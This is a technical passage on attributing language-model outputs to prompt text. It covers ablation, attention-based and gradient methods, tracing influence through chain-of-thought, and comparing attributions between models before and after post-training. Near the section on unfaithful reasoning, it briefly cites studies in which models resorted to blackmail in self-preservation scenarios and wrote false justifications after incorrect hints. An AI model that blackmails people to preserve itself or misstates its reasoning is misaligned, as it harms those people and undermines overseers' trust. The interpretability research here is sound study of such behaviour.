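Training adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the effects of real ablations. It uses 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes. After training, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

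In tests on three models of up to 8 billion parameters, AT2 performed about as well as the ContextCite approach with many ablations, and better than gradient norm or average attention. It did almost as well when trained on examples from a general dataset as on examples from the task itself. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using the attention of 1,152 heads to predict how much each region contributes to a model's reasoning.

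AT2's coefficients are learned for one model, and training may change what a head does. Coefficients learned on the reference model might predict ablations poorly in the updated one, and an analyst comparing the two models would then mistake the worse prediction for a shift in attribution. Learning separate coefficients for each model avoids this, but takes as much compute per model as running ContextCite with 32 calls on 2,000 prompts.

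### Choosing the pieces

Ablation can remove tokens, words, phrases, sentences or whole documents, and the choice determines what the score measures. Removing the token "chest" from "I have chest pain" leaves "I have pain", so the score measures how much the location matters, while removing the sentence measures how much the whole complaint matters. With leave-one-out, the sentence's score need not equal the sum of its tokens' scores.

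Small pieces also depend more on each other. If a patient writes "no chest pain", deleting "no" leaves a fluent prompt that reports chest pain. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to single words, its scores predicted the effects of random removals less well than they had for sentences. They suggest that a response may depend on many words at once, and that words interact too strongly for a linear formula to capture.

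Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the ones that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. This keeps the number of model calls manageable while showing more detail where it is useful. Analysts can also exclude parts of the prompt from scoring, such as the fixed wording of a template.

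### Choosing what goes in the gap

Removing text always means comparing the prompt with another input. The table shows six ways to remove "chest pain" from "I have mild chest pain."

| Method | What the model receives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "I have mild." | The effect of leaving the words out of the text |
| Attention mask | The original tokens, with "chest pain" hidden from other positions | The effect of blocking access to the words |
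| Mask token or zero embedding | A placeholder in place of the words | The difference between the words and the placeholder |
| Neutral text | "I have mild symptoms." | The effect of naming the symptom |
| Average over many fillings | "mild fever", "mild nausea" and so on | The difference between this symptom and a typical one |
| Meaningful alternative | "I have mild knee pain." | The difference between chest pain and knee pain |

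ContextCite deletes sentences, which moves all the later text to earlier positions. AT2 and Ye et al. use an attention mask, which leaves every other token in place. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) takes the averaging approach and measures how much a token raises the response's probability compared with leaving its position open to any token in the vocabulary.

Replacing prompt text with a meaningful alternative is the input-side counterpart of using a contrastive target, and the measured effect applies only to the chosen comparison. For example, replacing "mild" with "severe" could have a large effect even in a model that treats "mild chest pain" exactly like "chest pain".

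### Which methods work on closed models?

Deletion and rewording work on models whose weights are private, because they only require sending the model different text. Attention masks, zero embeddings, gradients and AT2 can't be used on those models because they need access to the model's internals.

| Method | Model calls for d pieces | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | Log-probabilities, or text only |
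| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | Log-probabilities, or text only |
| L-SHAP | Proportional to d | Log-probabilities, or text only |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in the published tests | Log-probabilities |
| AT2 | About 64,000 once, then less than one per response | Attention weights |

"Log-probabilities" here means the log-probabilities of a response that the analyst supplies. For a long response, an API that reports log-probabilities only for text the model generates isn't enough, because the model will usually write something different when part of the prompt is missing. Such an API may be enough for a one-word answer if it lists that word among the likely next tokens.

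When an API returns only text, the analyst has to generate a new response to each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several similarity measures. Attributions based on BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's internal representations, came closest to those based on log-probabilities. They still recommend log-probabilities where available, because those attributions were the most reliable across different tests. In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners rated the BERTScore attributions as more faithful, but the survey measured only how convincing the explanations seemed.

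Similarity is also a less specific target score. It can show that the advice changed when "mild" was removed, but not whether the advice became more or less urgent.

### When damaged prompts mislead

Ablation often creates prompts unlike anything in the model's training data, such as "I have mild." or a context with half its sentences missing. Researchers call such inputs *out of distribution*.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why removing words can produce misleading attributions. If a model's confidence falls when a word is removed, the removal caused the fall. But people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's response to an input with missing words, like its output on a baseline of zeros, depends partly on arbitrary factors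 such as the random initial values of its weights.

The effect of removing tokens depends on the replacement method. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from the inputs of two small text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and measured the loss of accuracy. Attention masks and mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. Deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method, and zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse. Averaging over plausible fillings was often more than 10 points worse, although some of those fillings may have changed the correct answer. The ranking may not hold for current chat models, most of which are trained without mask tokens.

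If the damage from deleting a word changes the score by about the same amount whichever word is deleted, a single model's ranking of the words may stay the same. Comparing two models is riskier because any difference in how they respond to damaged prompts becomes part of the attribution shift. Suppose both models compute 3c − 0.5m for every fluent prompt, so training has not changed how symptoms affect the score. But the updated model has learned to lower its score for garbled messages, and it subtracts 1 for "I have mild."

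| | Reference model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| "I have mild chest pain." | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| "I have mild." | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Leave-one-out score for "chest pain" | 3 | 4 |

The attribution shift for "chest pain" is +1, entirely because deleting the phrase leaves a broken sentence. Replacing it with "symptoms" would give a shift of 0, provided both models treat the new sentence as containing no chest pain. Instruction tuning could plausibly cause this difference, since the web text used in pretraining contains many fragments, while tuning may train an assistant to respond to them with a clarifying question.

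Hase and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether ablation results depend on a model's unfamiliarity with incomplete inputs. They trained a second set of BERT classifiers on both the normal inputs and copies with at least half the tokens hidden. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it changed the ablation results a great deal. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, they used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced a classifier's confidence. Removing those words lowered confidence by an average of 56 points for the ordinary classifiers and 32 points for those also trained on inputs with hidden tokens.

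Part of that gap reflects a real change in how the second set of classifiers uses its input. The damaged copies kept their original labels, so that set also learned to reach the same answer from less text. Ablation scores alone can't separate this change from a greater tolerance of strange inputs.

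## How is a whole response, including its reasoning, attributed to the prompt?

A response is usually much longer than a single choice between "Call" and "Rest", and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. An attribution method can explain each token separately, which produces a matrix with a row for each piece of the prompt and a column for each token of the response. Each entry is the contribution of the row's piece to the log-probability of the column's token.

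### Adding up the scores

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a prompt piece's leave-one-out or integrated-gradients score for the whole response is the sum of the per-token scores in its row. This holds only if every column uses the same response and the same baseline.

The total hides a good deal. Suppose an assistant has instructions to use bullet points, and answers a message about mild chest pain with a list of two items. With invented scores, and with each phrase treated as one column:

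| Prompt piece | Bullet | "Call an ambulance" | Bullet | "Try to stay calm" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use bullet points" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| "chest pain" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "mild" | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The formatting instruction gets the highest total, though it has no effect on the advice. "Mild" makes one piece of advice less likely and the other more likely, but these effects cancel out, so its total is 0, the same as for a word with no effect. Adding absolute values would give "mild" a score of 3 but would not show the direction of each effect.

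Long answers make this worse. If the response ran to 300 tokens and an instruction to reply in English raised each token's log-probability by 0.02, that instruction would score 6, twice as much as "chest pain". *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean over a passage's tokens instead of the sum, so that long passages don't get large scores just for being long. Within a single response, though, this divides every row's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

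### Choosing which tokens to explain

Analysts can also leave out the formatting and explain only the tokens that matter, such as "Call an ambulance" or the final number in a maths solution, but they then have to decide which tokens those are.

When there are two answers to compare, the first token where they differ is a natural target for attribution. The text before it is the same in both, so a single logit difference captures the choice between them. After that token, the model is continuing two different texts, so comparing them token by token no longer makes much sense.

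Tan and colleagues, who explained benchmark failures this way, had four language models each propose the first wrong token. Human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed and approved more than 86% of them, so people and models can locate an error fairly reliably.

The first difference between two responses may still be trivial. If one begins "You should call an ambulance" and the other "Please rest at home", attributing the choice of "You" over "Please" may reveal more about politeness than about urgency. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues accepted only replacements that corrected the response.

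### Direct and total influence

Language models also read what they have already written. Suppose an answer owes 0.05 of its attribution directly to a clause in the prompt, 0.90 to the model's written reasoning and 0.05 to the rest of the prompt. The reasoning owes 0.60 of its own attribution to the clause and 0.40 to the rest of the prompt. The clause's total influence on the answer is then

0.05 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.59

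Only 0.05 of this is *direct* influence. The other 0.54 passes through the reasoning.

Suppose a reference model answers immediately, and the clause's score is 0.59. After training, the model reasons at length before answering, and the clause's direct score drops to 0.05. The attribution shift is −0.54, although the answer depends on the clause as much as before. Any study of RLVR must address this problem if training lengthened the model's reasoning.

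Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, observed a similar drop without any training. They had Qwen3 8B answer retrieval questions either directly or after writing out its reasoning, and it answered correctly both ways. When they attributed the final answer using AttnLRP, reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of the prompt's key tokens that ranked in the top 10% of prompt tokens by attribution fell from 26% to below 10% when the model reasoned. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so a drop in direct scores is weak evidence that training made a model rely less on its prompt.

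### Following credit back through the reasoning

The obvious remedy is to attribute the answer to the reasoning and the reasoning to the prompt, then multiply the two attributions. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, does this with the same rule as the calculation above.

One step back, or *hop*, may not be enough, because much of a long piece of reasoning builds on earlier reasoning. Suppose only 0.20 of the reasoning's attribution goes directly to the clause and 0.70 goes to earlier reasoning. One hop gives the clause 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.23 and leaves 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 of the answer's attribution unassigned. Pan and colleagues used a single hop in their main experiments because they found that it resolved most dependencies. Using a fixed number of hops could be risky when comparing models, because it may leave more attribution unassigned for the model with longer reasoning, which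 would look like a loss of influence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, avoid choosing a number of hops. Their method, CAGE, scores each generated sentence against all the text before it, replaces negative scores with zero, and scales each sentence's scores to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scores and I is the identity matrix, the total influence along all paths is

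A + A² + A³ + ... = A(I − A)⁻¹

A contains the direct influence, A² contains the influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also adds up direct and indirect paths, for models that reason about images.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with adding up direct scores, using five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They deleted prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the response became less likely. CAGE did better in all 80 tabulated comparisons from the main tests, by an average of 11% on question answering and listing facts, and 16% on maths problems.

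The method's assumptions make attribution shifts harder to measure. A word like "mild", which makes urgent advice less likely, gets 0 instead of a negative score. Because the scores always add to 1, they would stay the same if training halved the raw score of every piece of text. Walker and Ewetz chose these restrictions because negative scores multiplied over many steps can change sign repeatedly and cancel.

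Tracing long reasoning has become much faster. Older methods had to run once for every generated token, which could take hours. FlashTrace treats a whole stretch of text as one target and adds up each source token's attention weights over that stretch, so it computes each source token's vector only once. It attributed 5,000 tokens in less than 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. On a question-answering dataset, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for a full token-by-token calculation, but its deletion score was about 10% worse.

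*Tokengeist* (2026) applies recursive tracing to conversations with AI agents, where the information behind an answer may be many turns back. On TauBench, a set of such conversations, two attention-based scoring methods found 18% of the true source turns on average with direct attribution. Tracing each assistant turn back through its own context raised this to 87%. But recursion also raised the figure from about 40% to 77% for a retrieval method that doesn't look inside the model, so finding the right source turn doesn't prove that the scores reflect how the model used it.

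### Scoring the reasoning and answer together

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of the reasoning and the answer together as the target score, so it needs no hops. A clause that shaped the reasoning gets credit because the reasoning is part of what the method explains. The method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each prompt token under study, keeping the response the same in both runs.

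The method then divides the difference between the two runs among the prompt tokens. Its backward pass resembles AttnLRP's, but it uses the change in each quantity between the runs instead of a slope at one point. When the model multiplies two quantities that both changed, each gets half of the interaction. The scores can be negative, and they satisfy completeness.

In the medical example, with an empty prompt as the baseline, these rules give +1 to "chest pain" and −1 to "mild" in both network A and network B, whereas AttnLRP scored the two networks differently. The rules don't always give matching scores, because the order of operations can matter. If a network multiplies three inputs that all go from 0 to 1, the input it multiplies last gets half the credit and the other two get a quarter each.

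When the target is the whole response, the scores measure how much each prompt token influenced everything the model wrote, so fifty sentences about a dead end can outweigh the one sentence that determined the answer. Recursive tracing attributes the answer itself and counts reasoning only to the extent that the answer depended on it.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace with Qwen3-8B on the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace, and it had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks. The deletion test replaces text with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline, which probably improves DeltaTrace's score. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds and FlashTrace took 12.2.

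Liang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how badly direct attribution fails. In one task, the model has to follow a chain of variable assignments. Pan and colleagues report that, on the two-hop version, AttnLRP ranked 21% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, compared with 70% for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues, who attributed only the answer tokens and ranked only tokens in the body of the passage, report 83% for AttnLRP and 72% for FlashTrace with three hops. Reasoning can evidently receive most of the attribution without changing which parts of the prompt rank highest. However, this doesn't make it safe to subtract one model's scores from another's, because the result depends on the size of the scores and not just their order.

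### Resampling the reasoning

These methods all keep the written reasoning fixed. If an analyst deletes a clause from the prompt but leaves a sentence of reasoning that repeats it, the answer may not change. To measure the clause's total effect, the analyst has to let the model write its reasoning again from the edited prompt.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resample in this way to find out which sentences of the reasoning matter:

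1. Cut the reasoning off just before a sentence and have the model continue 100 times.
2. Cut it off just after the sentence and have the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the continuations in step 1, keep those that begin with a sentence of a different meaning, as judged by an embedding model.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets, using KL divergence.

They applied this to DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard maths problems, using one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so resampling at every sentence takes roughly 14,400 continuations per response.

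Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the final answer more than calculations did. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was likely to give the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence began converting the number to decimal, which sharply raised its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19. An older technique, which forces the model to answer immediately, did not detect this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation.

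Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to a sentence while leaving the text unchanged, which measures the sentence's direct effect on later ones. The results correlated with those from resampling at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less room for indirect effects. The researchers consider these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. They describe the work, which covers 20 responses from one model, as preliminary.

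Some attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences, and they appeared to do so more strongly in the reasoning model than in its base model, Qwen-14B. This comparison measures attention, not influence, and a sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets.

*Thought Anchors* scores sentences of reasoning, but the same design would work for the prompt. An analyst could replace a clause in the prompt, sample 100 new responses and compare the answers. That would measure the clause's total effect on the model's answers in general, but it wouldn't explain any particular response.

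Wei and colleagues propose AttriCoT, an alternative that needs less compute. It removes each sentence of the prompt or reasoning in turn and measures how the log-probability of every later sentence changes. One forward pass gives the log-probabilities for all the later text, so 150 sentences need about 150 passes. On a set of maths problems, AttriCoT beat the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* by 3% to 19%, depending on the model. The test removed high-ranking sentences and measured the fall in log-probability, which is close to what AttriCoT measures.

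Across four models, the prompt's contribution relative to earlier reasoning started high, declined, and generally rose again in the middle or later part of the response. A single score for the whole response would hide this pattern. Wei and colleagues suggest that the later rise occurred because the models were checking their answers against the question, but they have not yet tested this.

### When the written reasoning doesn't carry the influence

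Multiplying credit through the reasoning assumes that the answer depends on the reasoning's content, which isn't always true. Wei and colleagues cite several studies in which models given incorrect hints wrote elaborate but false justifications. They also cite more recent evidence that written reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks.

A stated reason can also have little effect on what a model does. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied scenarios in which models resort to blackmail and found that sentences about self-preservation had only a small causal impact on that decision. If they deleted such a sentence only once, the model might express the same idea again a few lines later, so they count how many resamples it takes to eliminate the idea and measure the effect when it is completely absent.

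Attention patterns in models working on quantitative problems suggest that the models consult their reasoning, according to *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026). But attention alone can't show that changing the reasoning would have changed the answer.

A prompt clause can also affect the answer through the model's internal states at the reasoning tokens, since these states can draw on the prompt even when the reasoning text stays the same. An experiment that keeps the reasoning text fixed captures this effect together with the clause's direct effect on the answer. Resampling the reasoning also captures the clause's effect on which words the model writes.

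Checking whether the reasoning helps at all is a useful precaution. For most of its models, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) computes attributions only for responses where the full reasoning gives a better result than no reasoning. If an answer is just as likely without the reasoning, there is little reason to pass 90% of its credit through the reasoning. Even when the reasoning helps, it might do so partly by giving the model more positions at which to process the prompt.

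## How can attributions from two models be compared fairly?

Post-training usually changes what a model writes. Given the prompt "I have mild chest pain", the reference model might reply "Call an ambulance" and the updated model "Rest at home". An attribution explains one response under one model, so comparing attributions for each model's own response changes both the model and the response.

### Whose response to score

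A language model can compute the probability of any text, including text that another model wrote. Two models and two responses therefore give four attributions for each prompt word. In the medical example, let the target score be the log-odds of the response in question over the other response. Integrated gradients from an empty prompt then give "mild" these scores:

| | "Call an ambulance" (the reference model's response) | "Rest at home" (the updated model's response) |
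|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Updated model | −1 | +1 |

The signs differ between the columns because whatever counts against calling an ambulance counts in favour of resting.

Comparing each model's explanation of its own response gives 1 − (−0.5) = +1.5. This total has two parts:

- the model effect on a fixed response, −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5
- the effect of the response having changed, 1 − (−1) = +2

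The first part measures the effect of changing the model while the response stays "Call an ambulance", and the second measures the effect of changing the response while using only the updated model. The second part is larger than the total, but it has little to do with training, because the updated model is equally likely to give either reply to this prompt. Sampling it twice could produce the same difference of 2.

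The split can also be done in the other order. Changing the response first, under the reference model, gives a response effect of +1 and leaves a model effect of +0.5. The two model effects, −0.5 and +0.5, have opposite signs but describe the same change, which is that "mild" now favours resting over calling by an extra half point. Averaging them would give 0 and hide the change, so reporting the model effect separately for each response is safer.

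Attribution software can make this choice without the analyst noticing. Captum, an open-source library, explains the model's most likely output if the user doesn't supply a target text, according to *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023). Running Captum without a target text on two models produces the +1.5. Supplying the same target text to both models keeps the response the same.

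Published comparisons differ in which output they hold fixed across models. Tan and colleagues took errors that Olmo-3-7B-Think made 1,000 steps into supervised fine-tuning and scored the same pairs of tokens at later checkpoints. In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) compared versions of classical models such as random forests, and always explained the class that the later version predicted. In *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) used text from the training task. They fine-tuned models to turn building regulations into Python scripts and measured how deleting each word of a regulation changed the log-probability of a target script.

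Comparing models on text from only one of them can bias the result. Tan and colleagues chose cases in which the early checkpoint clearly preferred the wrong token. Some of those preferences will be extreme partly by chance, so later checkpoints would tend to look better even if training had done nothing systematic. Also collecting the final checkpoint's errors and scoring them at the early checkpoint would show how large this effect is.

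A fixed response may also be one that the other model would almost never write, such as a long reasoning trace scored under a pretrained model. The attribution is still valid, but it explains a very rare event. Reporting the response's average log-probability per token under both models lets readers judge how likely each model is to write it. *Model-diff* (2024) handles the same problem when comparing outputs by sampling texts from each model and scoring them under the other.

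### Chat templates and system prompts

A pretrained reference model may have had little or no training on the chat template's markers, which leaves two imperfect ways to present the prompt. The analyst can give both models the same tokens, including the markers, but the pretrained model's limited training on them may then affect every score. The analyst can instead give the pretrained model plain text, such as a question followed by "Answer:", but then the two models receive different prompts.

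Running both models on both formats shows how much this matters. Here are some invented scores for "chest pain":

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 2.0 | 2.1 |

When each model is given its usual format, the influence of "chest pain" seems to fall by 0.9 points after instruction tuning. It rises by 0.9 when both are given the chat template and falls by 1.0 when both are given plain text. With results like these, the analyst can't say whether instruction tuning raised or lowered the phrase's influence without naming the format.

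The problem mostly disappears when both models have been instruction-tuned with the same template, as in the experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues, but system prompts can still differ. If developers trained only the updated model with a particular system prompt, leaving it out may remove the behaviour under study, while including it may disrupt the reference model's behaviour. The analyst should again test both models with and without it. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the user doesn't provide one, so the analyst should check the final token sequence and not just the message.

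Adding special tokens can also change how the tokenizer splits text. Summing the token scores within each word makes the two models' attributions comparable again. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, point out that summing scores this way preserves the completeness of integrated gradients.

### A target score that doesn't depend on shared logit changes

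Suppose two models give identical probabilities for every prompt, but the second adds an extra amount g to all of its logits. The amount can depend on the prompt. For token a, the second model computes

exp(z(a) + g) / (sum of exp(z(v) + g)) = exp(g) · exp(z(a)) / (exp(g) · sum of exp(z(v)))

Adding the same function of the prompt, g, to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor exp(g) cancels. It does change the gradient of each logit, because the gradient of z(a) + g includes the gradient of g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit can take any pattern without changing the model's predictions. For example, if g is 5 when the prompt contains "please" and 0 otherwise, "please" gains 5 points of influence on every logit, but the probability of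 each answer stays the same.

Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning all compute their objectives from probabilities, so they don't constrain g. It can therefore drift during post-training, and a change in a single logit's attributions would include that drift.

Log-probabilities escape the problem. The log-probability of token a is

log p(a) = z(a) − log(sum of exp(z(v)))

Adding g to every logit raises both terms by g, which cancels. The gradient shows the same thing:

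gradient of log p(a) = gradient of z(a) − sum of p(v) · (gradient of z(v))

The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of g enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two terms cancel. A logit difference also avoids the problem, because subtracting one logit from the other removes g.

Ablation results also depend on whether we measure logits or probabilities. In the second model, deleting "please" would lower every logit by 5 without changing any probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend checking changes in probability or accuracy, not only in logits, when deleting parts of an input.

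They also warn that the gradients of two models' losses can be very different even when the losses are nearly the same. A function with tiny, rapid ripples has almost the same values as a smooth one but very different slopes. Leave-one-out scores depend only on values, so if two models' target scores never differ by more than 0.01 on the inputs in question, their leave-one-out scores can't differ by more than 0.02.

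Comparing two models by a logit difference requires a pair of tokens that is plausible under both. A pretrained model might follow a message about chest pain with another question, giving "Call" and "Rest" a combined probability of 1%. The logit difference between them is well defined but almost irrelevant to what the model would write. If their combined probability rises to 90% after instruction tuning, the logit difference doesn't show that change, so the results should also include the combined probability.

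### Scale

Training can make a model more confident without changing the relative influence of any word. Suppose the reference model computes 3c − 0.5m, as before, and the updated model simply doubles this to 6c − m. For "mild chest pain", the log-odds of urgent care rises from 2.5 to 5 and the probability from 92.4% to 99.3%. The score for "chest pain" now depends heavily on the target and the method:

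| Target score and method | Reference model | Doubled model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, either method | 3 | 6 | Doubles |
| Probability, leave-one-out | 0.55 | 0.72 | Rises by a third |
| Probability, gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.040 | Falls about fivefold |
| Log-probability, leave-one-out | 0.90 | 1.31 | Rises by almost half |
| Log-probability, gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.040 | Falls almost sixfold |

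The probability's gradient includes the factor p(1 − p), which falls from 0.070 to 0.0066 and more than outweighs the doubling of the log-odds gradient. The log-probability's gradient includes the factor 1 − p instead, which falls from 0.076 to 0.0067. Log-probabilities therefore solve the problem of shared logit changes but not the problem of this shrinking factor. Leave-one-out is less affected because deleting "chest pain" moves the model well away from the flat part of the curve.

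The log-odds is the clearest target for attribution when the choice is between two short answers. Long responses have no equally simple target. A long response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, and the gradient for each token shrinks as that token's probability approaches 1. If the updated model assigns a response a much higher probability, its gradient scores could drop for that reason alone.

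### What normalising repairs and hides

Doubling every logit is equivalent to halving the sampling temperature, and an analyst may not want to count that as a change in how the model uses its prompt. Dividing each model's scores by some measure of their overall size removes this difference in scale. The table shows the raw scores and four normalised versions for the original medical example. In that example, integrated gradients give "chest pain" and "mild" scores of 3 and −0.5 in the reference model and 1 and −1 in the updated model.

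| Scores | Reference model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3, −0.5 | 1, −1 |
| Divided by their sum | 1.2, −0.2 | Undefined, since the sum is 0 |
| Absolute values, divided by their sum | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Divided by the largest absolute value | 1, −0.17 | 1, −1 |
| Divided by the root mean square | 1.39, −0.23 | 1, −1 |

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores suits models whose outputs have different units. *SMACE* (2021), a method for explaining decisions that combine several models, does this to compare a customer's risk of leaving with the customer's value to a business. But when positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the sum is close to 0 and the normalised scores become very large.

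Absolute values prevent this but discard the sign. In the table, the share for "mild" rises from 14% to 50%, but the shares don't show whether the word supports urgent care or counts against it. They also don't show which word's score changed, because shares must add up to 100% and a smaller share for one word means a larger share for the others. If "mild" had kept its score of −0.5 and "chest pain" had dropped from 3 to 0.5, the share for "mild" would also be 50%.

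*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares attribution methods for image models, discards still more information by taking absolute values and then rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. This is reasonable for comparing where methods place their scores in an image. In the medical example, it would give "mild" a score of 0 in the reference model because it is the less influential of the two expressions. It would fail in the updated model because both expressions have the same absolute score.

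Tan and colleagues divide each token's score by the largest absolute score among the non-special tokens, which keeps the signs and prevents attention sinks from setting the scale. However, every score then depends on a single token, so if the most influential token in the updated model has an unusually high score, all the other tokens seem to lose influence.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, consider dividing scores by their maximum suitable for display but not for measuring distances between models. The maximum is noisy and can keep growing as the number of scores increases. For scores that follow a standard normal distribution, the largest of 100 averages about 2.5 and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9, so words in long prompts would get smaller normalised scores just because the prompts are long. Binder and colleagues divide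 by the root mean square instead, which uses every score. They avoid the standard deviation because it measures spread around the average score, whereas the meaningful reference point is 0, the score of a feature that contributes nothing.

All these methods hide changes in overall influence. If training cut the influence of every prompt word to a tenth, the normalised scores would stay the same. In their heat maps comparing types of fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues coloured all three models' scores on a shared scale and could see that the same words scored higher in some models than in others. When comparing models of different sizes, they gave each model its own scale, which makes the patterns easier to see but prevents readers from comparing the size of the scores across models. Publishing the raw scores alongside the normalised ones avoids this trade-off.

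Tests of attribution faithfulness also have a scale problem. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) found that the lowest and highest possible results of a deletion test differed between models. Correcting for these limits substantially changed the ranking of the models but preserved the ranking of the attribution methods. Without this correction, attributions can therefore appear less faithful after training when only the possible range of results has changed.

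### Summary measures

A 500-word prompt has 500 attribution shifts, which researchers usually reduce to one or two numbers. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) calls the choice of measure a fundamental question. The next table compares three measures on three possible updates to a reference model whose scores are 3 and −0.5.

| Updated scores for "chest pain" and "mild" | Sum of absolute shifts | Cosine similarity | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
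|---|---|---|---|
| 6, −1 (both double) | 3.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3, +0.5 ("mild" reverses) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1, −1 (the medical example) | 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

The sum of absolute shifts is largest for the first update, which changes only confidence. The other two measures don't depend on scale, so they correctly show no change in pattern for that update.

Cosine similarity treats each model's scores as a vector and measures the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 for the same pattern at any scale, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for opposite ones. Shi and colleagues used it to compare full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA (LoRA with the frozen weights stored in 4-bit precision). On 79 regulations, the average similarity between the LoRA and QLoRA versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.451. Their similarities to the fully fine-tuned version were significantly lower, at 0.293 and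 0.288. This suggests that full fine-tuning produced a different pattern, but the attribution analysis used only one model of each type, and two full fine-tuning runs with different random seeds might also have a similarity of only 0.29. The study also didn't score the model before fine-tuning, so it can't show which version's attributions changed most.

Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the shares as probability distributions. If p and q are the two models' shares of absolute attribution, and m is their average, then

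JSD = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical shares to log 2, or about 0.69. Hemmat and Fatemi use it to distinguish models that redistribute their reliance on features from models that only reweight it. Because it uses absolute values, it is 0 in the second row of the table, even though "mild" has changed from counting against urgent care to counting for it. It also treats all words as equally unrelated, so moving credit from "chest" to "pain" counts as much as moving it to a sentence about the weather. This is a good reason to score phrases.

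Rank correlation compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. In a long prompt, most words have scores near 0, and their order is largely noise. Binder and colleagues prove that, unless the two rankings tend to run in opposite directions, expected rank correlation is lowest when they are unrelated. Random noise can make them unrelated as easily as a real difference between models can. Noise also lowers ordinary correlation. If half the variance in each model's scores is independent noise, two models with the same true scores will have an ordinary correlation of about 0.5.

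Top-k overlap leaves out the unimportant words by comparing only the k highest-scoring words from each model. It divides the number of words that appear on both lists by the number of distinct words across the two lists. Two lists of ten with six words in common have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same measure to the 1,000 highest-scoring connections inside each model, using identical prompts before and after post-training.

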